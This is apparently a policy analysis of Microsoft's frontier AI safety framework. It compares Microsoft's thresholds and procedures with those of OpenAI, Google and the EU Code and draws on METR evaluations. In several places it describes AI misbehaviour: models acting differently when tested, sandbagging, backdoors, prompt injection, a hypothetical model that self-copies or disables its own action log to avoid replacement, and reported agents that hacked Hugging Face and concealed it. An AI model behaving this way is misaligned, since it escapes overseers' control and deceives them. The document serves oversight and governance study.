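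The line between medium and high matters most, because further review begins at high. In all three columns, the two levels differ in more than one way, so a model can meet part of the description of high without meeting the rest.

For CBRN weapons, a model's rating rises from medium to high if it helps less qualified people or helps create something new, and if the help amounts to "meaningful uplift" rather than "some assistance". Read literally, this means that help for an expert working on a known threat never rates above medium, however great it is. People with doctorates in microbiology have rarely tried to build a weapon, so they may need more help than Microsoft perhaps assumes, and a known pathogen can be as deadly as a new one. A model that took one of these experts from a vague idea to a working weapon should surely get a high rating, but assessors would have to go beyond the wording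 to give it one.

The gap between the medium and high descriptions is wider for cyberattacks. Suppose a novice asks a model to break into a dental practice and lock its files for ransom, and the model carries out the whole attack. This goes well beyond the medium description, which covers help with planning simple deception. But the high description refers to critical infrastructure, which suggests that "highly disruptive or destructive" means something larger than closing one dental practice for a week. The framework doesn't say whether assessors should rate such a case medium or high. Rating it high would be safer, since that leads to further review rather than a ban.

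For autonomy, the medium description stops at "a few hours" of work and the high description starts at "multiple days", so a model that can do exactly one day's work falls between them. A model that completes week-long tasks but sometimes needs a person to help it recover from a complex error also falls between them.

### Placing GPT-6 Astra on the autonomy scale

Outsiders can test the autonomy thresholds more easily than the others, because METR measures something similar. METR pays skilled professionals to complete its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the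 model may finish much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

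A working week is about 40 hours, or five days, which counts as "multiple days", so GPT-6 Astra belongs in the high row if judged on length alone. This placement is an inference from the two documents, not a rating by Microsoft.

Measurement errors probably don't change the answer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler, re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate would become a range from about 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours is slightly more than two working days. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

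The time a task takes people also seems to be a reasonable measure of its difficulty for AI in the range that matters to Microsoft. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Microsoft's dividing lines, at about an hour, a few hours and several days, are all above 30 minutes. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks, because METR's older collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours and, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

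The bigger problem is that METR and Microsoft aren't measuring quite the same thing. Microsoft says that a high-rated model "can" complete tasks that take several days, but doesn't give a success rate. METR's best-known figure is based on a 50% success rate, and few managers would say that an employee can do week-long assignments if they fail half of them. But an attacker who can run a model many times may need it to succeed only once.

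Microsoft also mentions "generalist" tasks and correcting complex errors. METR's long-running measurements mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that real jobs are messier and that its human testers resemble new hires, who lack the background knowledge of experienced staff. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

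Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's internal data make the difference clearer. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. This is roughly comparable to METR's 50% horizon, but at a few hours instead of a week. According to Faisal, the author and investor Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate that its agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

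| Evidence | Length of task | Success rate | Closest rating by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, reported by Faisal | About a working week | Probably 50% | High |
| OpenAI's research tasks, reported by Udinmwen | Two to four hours | 46% | Medium |
| OpenAI's research tasks, estimated by Naam | About 16 minutes | 80% | Low |

The last two rows describe OpenAI's agents in general, so they may not refer to GPT-6 Astra alone. Some of the tasks employees give agents may also be impossible, which would make the agents look less capable than they are. Even so, the table shows that the rating depends on which tasks and success rate the assessor chooses. Microsoft hasn't specified either, so an assessor could defend any of the first three levels.

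A high rating seems to fit the rest of the framework best. Microsoft tells testers to bring out a model's full ability, which suggests judging what it can do under good conditions rather than how reliably it handles an employee's vague instructions. OpenAI has also described abilities close to the threshold. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction, so this doesn't prove that it can complete such tasks autonomously and correct complex errors, as Microsoft's threshold requires.

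A model can also be rated high if it completes the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. OpenAI's data suggest that its agents don't meet this criterion. According to Udinmwen, they fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't appear to reach the critical level, which requires full automation of AI research and development. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The critical description leaves out an important possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research while people remain in charge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this kind of acceleration, and Newsroom America gives the possible effect as a factor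 of two. Outsiders can't check the figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if a model doubled the pace of progress and still needed human direction, it would remain at the high level under Microsoft's wording.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from four hours to 40 in about a year, or 3.3 doublings. The best models could therefore go from the middle of the medium range to well inside the high range in the twelve months that Microsoft now allows between discussions of how to improve the framework.

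### Where the procedure could fail

A narrow specialist model might never reach the deeper assessment. For example, a model that designs viruses from genetic data might be unable to solve a logic puzzle, write software or read a long report. It could greatly help someone build a biological weapon, yet it would do badly on nearly all the general benchmarks. It might not even reach the screening, because training it could take much less computation than the legal thresholds, and the laws Microsoft names are aimed at models with broad uses. Microsoft's Responsible AI program would still cover the model, but it wouldn't go through the framework's weapons tests.

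The framework doesn't discuss this hypothetical example. Microsoft could reply that it designed the framework for general-purpose models and that its other rules can deal with specialist ones. That would be reasonable if those rules included an equally demanding test for biological weapons. The framework says only that all models undergo "relevant evaluation", without specifying the test.

Microsoft also doesn't set a number for "meaningful uplift", a weakness that affects even models that go through the full procedure. Two assessors could agree that a model helps a chemistry graduate finish a step 30% faster but disagree about whether that help is meaningful. Microsoft doesn't say whether uplift should be measured by speed, cost, the chance of success or the number of people who could carry out an attack.

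Researchers can quantify some kinds of uplift. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison resembles the one Microsoft wants to make, because it measures how much more a newer model helps than a tool people already have.

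Researchers couldn't run the same trial for biological weapons, because they can't ask volunteers to make one. They would have to use harmless substitutes or test separate steps, and judge how well the results apply to a real attack. Speed may also be the wrong measure, because an attacker who succeeds in seven months instead of a year has gained less from the model than one who would have failed without it. Even with a precise result, Microsoft would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. METR's figure of 1.8 would be more useful to readers of the framework if they knew whether Microsoft would consider it meaningful.

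Another problem is that the autonomy thresholds don't mention a threat actor. Microsoft describes who receives the help and what they are trying to do for weapons and cyberattacks, but describes only the work for autonomy. The danger might therefore come from a criminal who uses the model, from a company that automates its research too quickly, or from the model acting against its instructions. This makes the instruction about elicitation hard to apply, because testers are supposed to allow for the resources of the relevant attackers without knowing who they are.

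Microsoft rates a model again after adding safeguards, which works well enough for CBRN weapons but causes problems for autonomy. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to answer questions about it can meet the description of low risk, which explicitly includes models that don't respond. The autonomy rating depends on how much work the model can do without help, and a filter that blocks criminal requests doesn't change that. Read literally, the framework would require Microsoft to make the model worse at the long tasks its customers pay for.

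Microsoft probably doesn't intend this. Its assessors could use the wider risk assessment to conclude that a model with good monitoring and limited access poses only a medium risk, even though it can still work alone for days. That would be sensible, but the autonomy thresholds would then no longer determine the rating after safeguards. Microsoft would need another standard for deciding when safeguards are good enough, and it hasn't published one.

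METR's tasks became outdated quickly, which supports Microsoft's argument that qualitative thresholds keep the framework flexible, since a written description can stay useful after a particular test no longer is. If Microsoft had tied its high rating to a benchmark score in January 2026, it might have needed a new score by May.

Microsoft could still keep this flexibility if it published its current interpretation of the thresholds. It could leave the thresholds as they are and publish a separate note with the tests it currently uses, the success rate it expects and some examples of meaningful uplift, then update the note whenever a test became saturated. Some details of the weapons tests would have to stay secret, but the autonomy tests mostly involve ordinary work and need less secrecy.

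Microsoft plans to change the first screening. In both editions, it says general benchmarks are currently the most useful early warning, but that it intends to move towards testing directly for the tracked capabilities as evaluations mature. The 2026 version extends this plan to loss of control and harmful manipulation, which don't have thresholds yet. Direct tests would be much better at detecting the virus-designing model, because its poor general reasoning would no longer hide its skill at biology. But to detect it, Microsoft would also have to test models below the legal computation thresholds, which the plan doesn't mention.

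## What happens to capabilities Microsoft studies but does not track?

When a risk isn't on its tracked list, Microsoft leaves it to research if it seems distant or speculative, or sends it to the Responsible AI program if it depends on use, culture or law. The program has reviewers and written rules, and Microsoft publishes figures on its work every year. Microsoft publishes far less about the research. It hasn't named the capabilities it studies, described the evidence that would move one onto the tracked list, or set a deadline for deciding.

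### How the two editions differ

Microsoft rewrote its account of how a capability gets onto the list in the 2026 version.

| Subject | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| How Microsoft looks for new risks | Studies "a range of potential capability-related risks" | Names six methods, including horizon scanning and incident monitoring |
| When it assesses severity and likelihood | Continually | When it identifies a new risk |
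| Which risks go on the list | The highest-priority ones | Those that threaten national security or public safety at scale |
| When it revisits the list | Frequently | No separate promise |
| When it discusses improving the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of new developments. Naming the methods is an improvement, because readers of the 2025 version could not tell how Microsoft conducted its study.

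The new rule for what goes on the list is harder to interpret. Microsoft has dropped the ranking that the 2025 wording implied. It now says that the risks it leaves off the list don't threaten national security or public safety at scale, which is why they are left off, and that its wider governance program handles them. Taken literally, this leaves nothing dangerous for the research route, because anything dangerous enough would already be on the list.

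The introduction to Microsoft's framework leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research, and some of those could be as dangerous as the ones Microsoft tracks. So when a capability isn't on the tracked list, a reader can't tell whether Microsoft thinks it is too distant, thinks it could never do large-scale harm, or hasn't considered it. Microsoft also says many others in industry and academia are invested in this research, so a capability might count as studied even if most of the work happens elsewhere.

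Microsoft no longer promises to revisit the list frequently. This may matter less than it seems, because the company never defined "frequently" and still says it will update the framework to keep pace with new developments. But the only scheduled review is now the yearly discussion of the whole framework, which doesn't have to include the list. Counting from February 2026, the next discussion could be as late as February 2027. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, must review any resulting change before the company adopts it.

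Microsoft says in its change log that it adjusted the schedule to match its regulatory obligations. It could still review its list more often than those obligations require. The old schedule had no visible effect, since a discussion was due around August 2025 and the change log has no entry between the two editions. Microsoft may have held the discussion and decided to change nothing, but it doesn't publish a record of these meetings.

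### What a place on the list changes

Adding a capability to the list has little effect on the first screening, the leading indicator assessment. This assessment measures general skills, so Microsoft runs much the same benchmarks on a new model whether the list has three capabilities or five.

Microsoft treats tracked capabilities differently from the deeper assessment onward, when it tests and rates the model on each one. If the rating is high, Microsoft must bring it down before release and protect the model's weights against most cybercrime groups and against its own insiders, for instance by encrypting the weights and limiting access to a few teams. It also commits to publishing the model's risk classification and, in the 2026 version, to reporting on tracked capabilities when regulations require it. Not all of this applies yet to the two capabilities added in 2026, because Microsoft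 hasn't written thresholds for them.

None of these steps is required for a capability that Microsoft studies but does not track. Suppose that in 2025 Microsoft's testers had found, during open-ended red teaming, that a new model could rent servers and copy itself onto them. The assessors would have had no threshold for self-copying, so they could not have rated it. If the model had been rated medium for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, the written procedure would have allowed its release under the ordinary rules.

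Microsoft might well have held the model back anyway. It promises to pause if it finds "a risk" it can't sufficiently mitigate, and doesn't explicitly limit that promise to tracked capabilities. But the promise comes at the end of a passage about rating models again after safeguards are applied, so it is at least as natural to read it as covering only tracked capabilities. Either way, the staff would have had to decide without a written standard, and the framework wouldn't have required them to publish what they found.

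### How the Responsible AI program works

The program is much better documented. It rests on the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that Microsoft first wrote in 2019 and has recently rebuilt. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure, in which one chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops and another covers outside companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

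This structure lets Microsoft respond to a new risk by adding a scenario requirement without rewriting the rest of the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, mentions stricter risk management for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities as an example of a targeted requirement. The Standard also incorporates the framework, so teams that follow the Standard's requirements for frontier models should also meet the framework's expectations.

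Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, including risks to security, privacy and users' psychological wellbeing. Before releasing a product, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and an internal tool directs them to the requirements that apply. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features.

It also carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews over the same period. These reviews cover AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get priority for healthcare would qualify. More than 30% of the cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy.

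One of them was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. The team tested how well it resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Cowork must get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It can access only what the user can. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

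These are sensible controls for an office assistant, but they apply to only one product. A different agent built on the same model would need its own. The framework's autonomy rating, by contrast, is supposed to describe how much a model can do by itself in any product. The program is therefore a good way to handle risks that vary with the product, such as bad medical advice or unfair treatment of job applicants, but a weaker substitute for tracking when the danger comes from the model itself.

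The program existed in much the same form before the rebuild. In its April 2025 submission to the OECD, Microsoft divided uses that need extra care into three groups. Restricted uses have limits that its Office of Responsible AI sets and periodically updates. Sensitive uses must be reported to the office. Unsupported uses are ones that people might foreseeably try but that Microsoft didn't design or test the system for.

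Microsoft also told the OECD that in 2024 it had extended its automated tests to cover the generation of election-critical information and the reproduction of protected material such as song lyrics and news. Both risks depend heavily on local law, so they fit the program well. Outsiders know which risks Microsoft added and roughly when, but they know less about anything on the research route.

The submission is limited evidence because the OECD publishes these reports without reviewing or verifying them. The American think tank Brookings also found that the reporting scheme offers limited comparability and leaves its purpose and audience unclear. The April 2025 report describes the program as it was before the Standard's redesign. Microsoft filed another report on 2 October 2026.

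### The Emerging Technologies program

In 2025, the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies program to look at new AI capabilities before formal policy covers them and to give early guidance to the teams building them. Microsoft's two examples are memory, which lets a system retain information about a user between conversations, and agents that operate a computer as a person would.

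Memory is an example of a new capability that became the subject of a written rule. Microsoft held a workshop on it with outside experts, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. It then refined its policies, and its new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers conversations that combine memory with personalisation. The policy requires measures to stop systems from seeming too human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people. Microsoft doesn't say how much of this came from the Emerging Technologies program.

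It would be useful to see the same path for capabilities that might be added to the framework's list. Microsoft doesn't say that the Emerging Technologies program proposes candidates for that list, and both published examples are product features rather than obvious threats to national security. The program may still contribute internally, since someone who found an alarming new ability through this work would presumably tell the people who maintain the framework.

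### What outsiders can see of the research

Microsoft's researchers publish some work on abilities that a company might want to track. According to the 2026 transparency report, they found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as hypothetical or free of consequences. The framework's ratings are useful only if models behave in tests as they would in real use. Other researchers built a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when given a trigger phrase.

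A list of research topics compiled from such papers would mix capabilities Microsoft might track with topics its researchers study out of scientific curiosity, and it would omit any work Microsoft keeps private. In its OECD submission, Microsoft says only that it "may publish" what its experts find about emerging risks. The examples it gives, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, are attacks that get past a model's safeguards rather than capabilities the company might start tracking.

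Microsoft also reports that its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and that over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, CBRN risks and command injection, an attack that makes a system run an intruder's commands. Incident monitoring of this kind provides valuable information about risks that people already know to look for. It is less likely to reveal a speculative capability, because there are no incidents to report until a model has it, so Microsoft has to rely mainly on the other five methods to find such capabilities.

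### OpenAI names what it studies

OpenAI was more open about such capabilities two months after Microsoft published the first edition of its framework. In addition to three tracked categories, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five "research categories" and gives a definition and a possible response for each of the five.

| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's possible response |
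|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as a serious cyberattack | If the model rates high or critical in a tracked category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in safety tests than in real conditions | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
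| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, causing severe harm | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls placed on it | If the model rates high or critical in a tracked category, require safeguards that still hold |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or secretly speed up a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

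Some of these capabilities could affect how OpenAI treats a model even before OpenAI tracks them. For example, if a model seems to be sandbagging, assessors might rate it on the most it could plausibly do rather than on its score. These are potential responses rather than firm commitments, but Microsoft hasn't published anything similar for the capabilities it studies.

OpenAI also explains what a capability needs to become tracked. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, be measurable, and enable an outcome that people couldn't achieve with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts a capability in the research group if no one can measure it rigorously yet, or if it isn't directly harmful but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Researchers can therefore tell that a reliable test for self-copying might help move that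 capability onto the tracked list.

By publishing its categories, OpenAI also gave critics something specific to dispute. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted moving nuclear and radiological risks to the research categories but strongly objected to moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication there. OpenAI considered the thinking about these threats too immature, but Mowshowitz cited a report from that week on RepliBench, a benchmark for self-copying, as evidence that models were getting close to copying themselves. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its choice. Critics couldn't have made the same objection to Microsoft, because it hadn't said whether it was studying self-copying.

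OpenAI's approach isn't fully transparent either. It reviews its research categories "periodically", with no deadline, and promises to share summaries of its findings only where feasible. A group of company leaders decides whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend a change. OpenAI has published the names of the categories and some of the criteria, but like Microsoft, it could leave a capability in a research category for years without breaking its commitments.

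### How long should the list be?

There is a good case for keeping the tracked list short. Each capability needs its own threat scenarios, tests and thresholds, and only a limited number of people can do this work well. A team that has to assess fifteen capabilities before a launch will probably spend less time on biological weapons than one assessing five. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own high bar for tracking capabilities, which is meant to ensure that the most severe risks get enough attention.

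A company also gains little by tracking a capability it can't yet test, because it would have to publish a rating based on guesswork or leave the rating blank. Such a capability belongs in research until someone develops a decent test. California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so Microsoft has reason to list only capabilities it can assess. The same rule might tempt a company to leave out a capability that would be expensive or awkward to deal with.

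Microsoft's own argument for proportionate effort is that the first screening spares less capable models from requirements they don't need. That is a reason to assess fewer models, but it doesn't settle how many capabilities to look for in the few that reach the deeper assessment.

The main objection to Microsoft's approach is its secrecy. If a model caused serious harm through a capability that wasn't on the list, Microsoft could truthfully say it had been studying a range of risks. Outsiders would have no way to check whether this was one of them, how long the company had known about it, or why it hadn't acted. They also can't help much beforehand, because a scientist with evidence about a neglected danger doesn't know whether Microsoft is already working on it or has dismissed it.

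Microsoft could address these objections and still track only five capabilities. It could publish the names of the others it studies, the evidence it is waiting for, and the date by which it will next consider each. Some details would have to stay confidential, especially about weapons. But "sandbagging" and "autonomous replication" are broad labels that researchers already discuss openly, so it's hard to see how a malicious person would benefit from learning that Microsoft studies them.

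## Why were loss of control and harmful manipulation added in 2026, and what does tracking them involve?

Microsoft probably added loss of control and harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names both, though the company hasn't said so directly. So far, tracking them consists mostly of research. The 2026 version defines each capability and puts it on the formal list, but it doesn't describe the low, medium, high and critical levels for either one, so assessors have no criteria for rating a model.

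### The change log and the three laws

In the change log at the end of the 2026 version, Microsoft describes it as a one-year update "following finalization of" the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The first of the six changes listed is the addition of harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft gives reasons for some of the other changes but not for this one. "Following" could mean that the three texts prompted the additions or only that they came earlier.

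The EU Code is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Microsoft has signed it. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks in their most powerful models: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

California's law deals with catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. It names three ways a model could cause one. The model could give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature passed a bill with a shorter list in June 2025, but amendments agreed when the governor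 signed it that December brought it closer to California's.

| Microsoft's 2026 list | EU Code | California | New York, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Covered only as a serious crime by a model acting alone |
| Advanced autonomy | A source of risk, not one of the four | Not named separately | Not named separately |
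| Loss of control | Named | Named, as evading control | Not named separately |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Not named | Not named |

Only the EU Code names harmful manipulation. California's definition would exclude a rigged election campaign that injured nobody and damaged no property. It might cover a model that defrauded people of a billion dollars without human oversight, because the law counts theft by false pretences.

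Microsoft's wording also suggests that it drew on the Code, because the two texts share phrases that are unlikely to have been written independently. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and Microsoft uses the same three verbs in the same order. For manipulation, both texts refer to the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs.

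Microsoft may also have been influenced by SaferAI's researchers, who had singled out these two omissions in the 2025 version, and by Google DeepMind's policy, which already covered manipulation and misalignment. Another possibility is that Microsoft came to think the dangers were closer, but it cites no new evidence.

If the Code was the main reason, the next addition to the list may depend more on EU regulators than on Microsoft's search for new risks. One advantage is that a company would find it harder to quietly drop a capability that a regulator expects to see. But Microsoft kept advanced autonomy, so it didn't simply replace its list with the Code's.

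### What the definitions cover

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine effective human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that when deployed it no longer reliably responds to attempts to direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft doesn't explain the three adjectives. A deceptive mechanism might be falsely reporting that a task has stopped while it continues on another server. A self-reinforcing one might be using access to one system to gain access to more.

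Whether a model can do this depends partly on the controls around it. A model that evades a monitor checking one action in a hundred might not evade one that checks every action. A rating would therefore mean little unless Microsoft specified which controls it assumed.

Loss of control also depends on whether the model would try to escape. When a terrorist asks for help with a nerve agent, the model needs only the skill, because the terrorist already intends to do harm. A model that escapes control without being asked must also have a tendency to use its skill. Researchers call that tendency a propensity, but Microsoft's definition mentions only ability.

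The words "when deployed" could narrow the definition further. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and sometimes tried to conceal their activity. According to METR's August investigation, the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so they weren't serving customers. Microsoft doesn't say whether deployment includes use inside the company. If internal use is excluded, a similar incident in one of Microsoft's own laboratories might not count.

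Harmful manipulation has a shorter definition, the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Microsoft doesn't define "distort", the word that would distinguish manipulation from a public health campaign, which also tries to change what millions of people believe and do. The Code's description also covers manipulating a few people who make high-stakes decisions. Read literally, Microsoft's definition would leave out a model that persuaded a single head of state to go to war.

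Small effects matter at scale, but they are hard to measure. If a chatbot used by 50 million voters shifts one in 500 of them towards a candidate, it shifts 100,000 votes. To detect that shift reliably in an experiment, researchers would need about a million people in each of two groups, one that used the chatbot and one that didn't. To detect a shift of one in 20, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. Without a threshold, testers don't know how large an experiment to run.

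### What the rules require of a suspect model

The appendix to the 2026 version has a table of four risk levels for each of the three original capabilities, but a short paragraph for each of the new ones. In these almost identical paragraphs, Microsoft says that it is "studying and progressing methods" for dealing with the risk, and that it is researching how to evaluate models before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria", the rules for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

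The general rules still apply to every tracked capability. Microsoft commits to modelling the risks of each one, which should give testers scenarios to work on even before there are thresholds. To see how far the rules go, suppose a tester finds that Microsoft's new flagship model switches off the record of its actions when its input shows that staff plan to replace it.

A model reaches the deeper capability assessment only if it first shows frontier-level general ability. This filter is reasonable for loss of control, because a model would need planning and tool use to evade its overseers for long, and Microsoft screens for both. It works less well for manipulation, because persuasion is not one of the six general abilities. Like the specialist virus-designing model, a highly persuasive model trained on millions of sales calls might never score high enough in the first screening to receive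 the deeper assessment.

Even without a threshold, testers could document their work and involve outside experts in the deeper assessment. Elicitation is more awkward, because one of Microsoft's techniques is to fine-tune a model to perform better on the capability being tested. If testers trained the model to hide its actions, they would learn that it could do so, but not whether the original model tended to.

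The procedure has a problem at the rating step. Microsoft requires a score for each tracked capability, based on the thresholds in the appendix, and several later steps depend on that score.

| Step | General rule | What is missing for the two new capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Stronger security for a high or critical score | A score that would trigger more than the baseline protection |
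| Adding safeguards | Risk must end up low or medium | A description of low or medium to aim for |
| Approving release | Staff must argue that the risk is low or medium | A written standard for the argument |
| Informing the public | Microsoft publishes the model's risk classification | A classification to publish |

Read strictly, these rules would prevent Microsoft from releasing any model that reached the deeper assessment, because nobody could show that it rated low or medium on all five capabilities. Microsoft can't have intended that. The Executive Officers probably rely on the three ratings they have and whatever staff tell them about the other two capabilities.

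A sensible officer would hold back the model that switches off its own records, and could cite Microsoft's promise to pause when it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. But another officer could decide that the behaviour was a harmless quirk of one test without contradicting anything in the appendix.

Safeguards also need rethinking for loss of control. Microsoft's first example, training a model to refuse harmful requests, helps when the danger comes from the user but does little about a model that ignores its instructions. Two of Microsoft's other examples, monitoring and early release to a small group of trusted users, would be more useful.

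### What the EU Code asks of its signatories

The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. A company may use another kind of criterion for other risks if tiers don't suit them, but not for these four.

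Microsoft's published framework has no such tiers for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Even its tiers for the original capabilities might not count as measurable, because they depend heavily on the phrase "meaningful uplift". California's law similarly requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and the law lists evading control among the dangers.

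This doesn't show that Microsoft has broken the Code. These duties apply only to companies that have, or are about to have, a model the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories also give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, where necessary, so Microsoft could have shown regulators tiers that the public hasn't seen. In February 2026, however, it publicly described the acceptance criteria as a subject of research, which suggests it hadn't yet settled them.

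### Google's provisional levels

Google has defined levels for both risks, although the research is still unsettled. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, contains two kinds of level. At a "critical capability level", a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A "tracked capability level" is lower and covers harm that is significant but not severe.

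A model reaches Google's critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google must still develop and test safeguards before releasing such a model to the public. It must also support its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

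Google also recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not with the most expensive measures. It argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and that society has other ways to defend itself. Microsoft hasn't published its own reasoning on how strongly to protect a manipulative model, and it may disagree with Google's.

Google tracks a misalignment level called Stealth and Situational Awareness, which combines a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own setting with its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. Doubt is therefore enough for a model to reach the level, which is sensible because a capable model might conceal the danger. The phrase "basic oversight mechanisms"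 also gives testers some idea of which controls the model has to get around.

Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. It may then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google can also accept a model above the level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

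That exception is reasonable in principle, because a model that could deceive its overseers but never would is safe in this respect. But applying it depends on tests that a deceptive model might detect.

Google's levels have other weaknesses. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially" or list the high-stakes contexts it has identified, and it concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. It requires the remaining risk from misalignment to be acceptable before public release or high-risk internal use, but not before it develops a model further, so Microsoft's promise to pause development is stronger on paper.

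Still, because Google has defined a manipulation level, an outsider can ask whether a given model has reached it, and Google can use the definition to answer. Microsoft could publish a similar provisional definition and mark it as exploratory. It may be reluctant to, since a vague threshold could cause legal trouble in California, but it has already published vague thresholds for the original three capabilities.

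### Can terms of use deal with manipulation?

Microsoft also prohibits customers from using its generative AI services to intentionally misinform people or manipulate users' behaviour. In the appendix, it says it does this because persuasion-related risks "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts". The ban is in the terms of use for Microsoft's AI services, which also forbid any use that can harm individuals, organisations or society.

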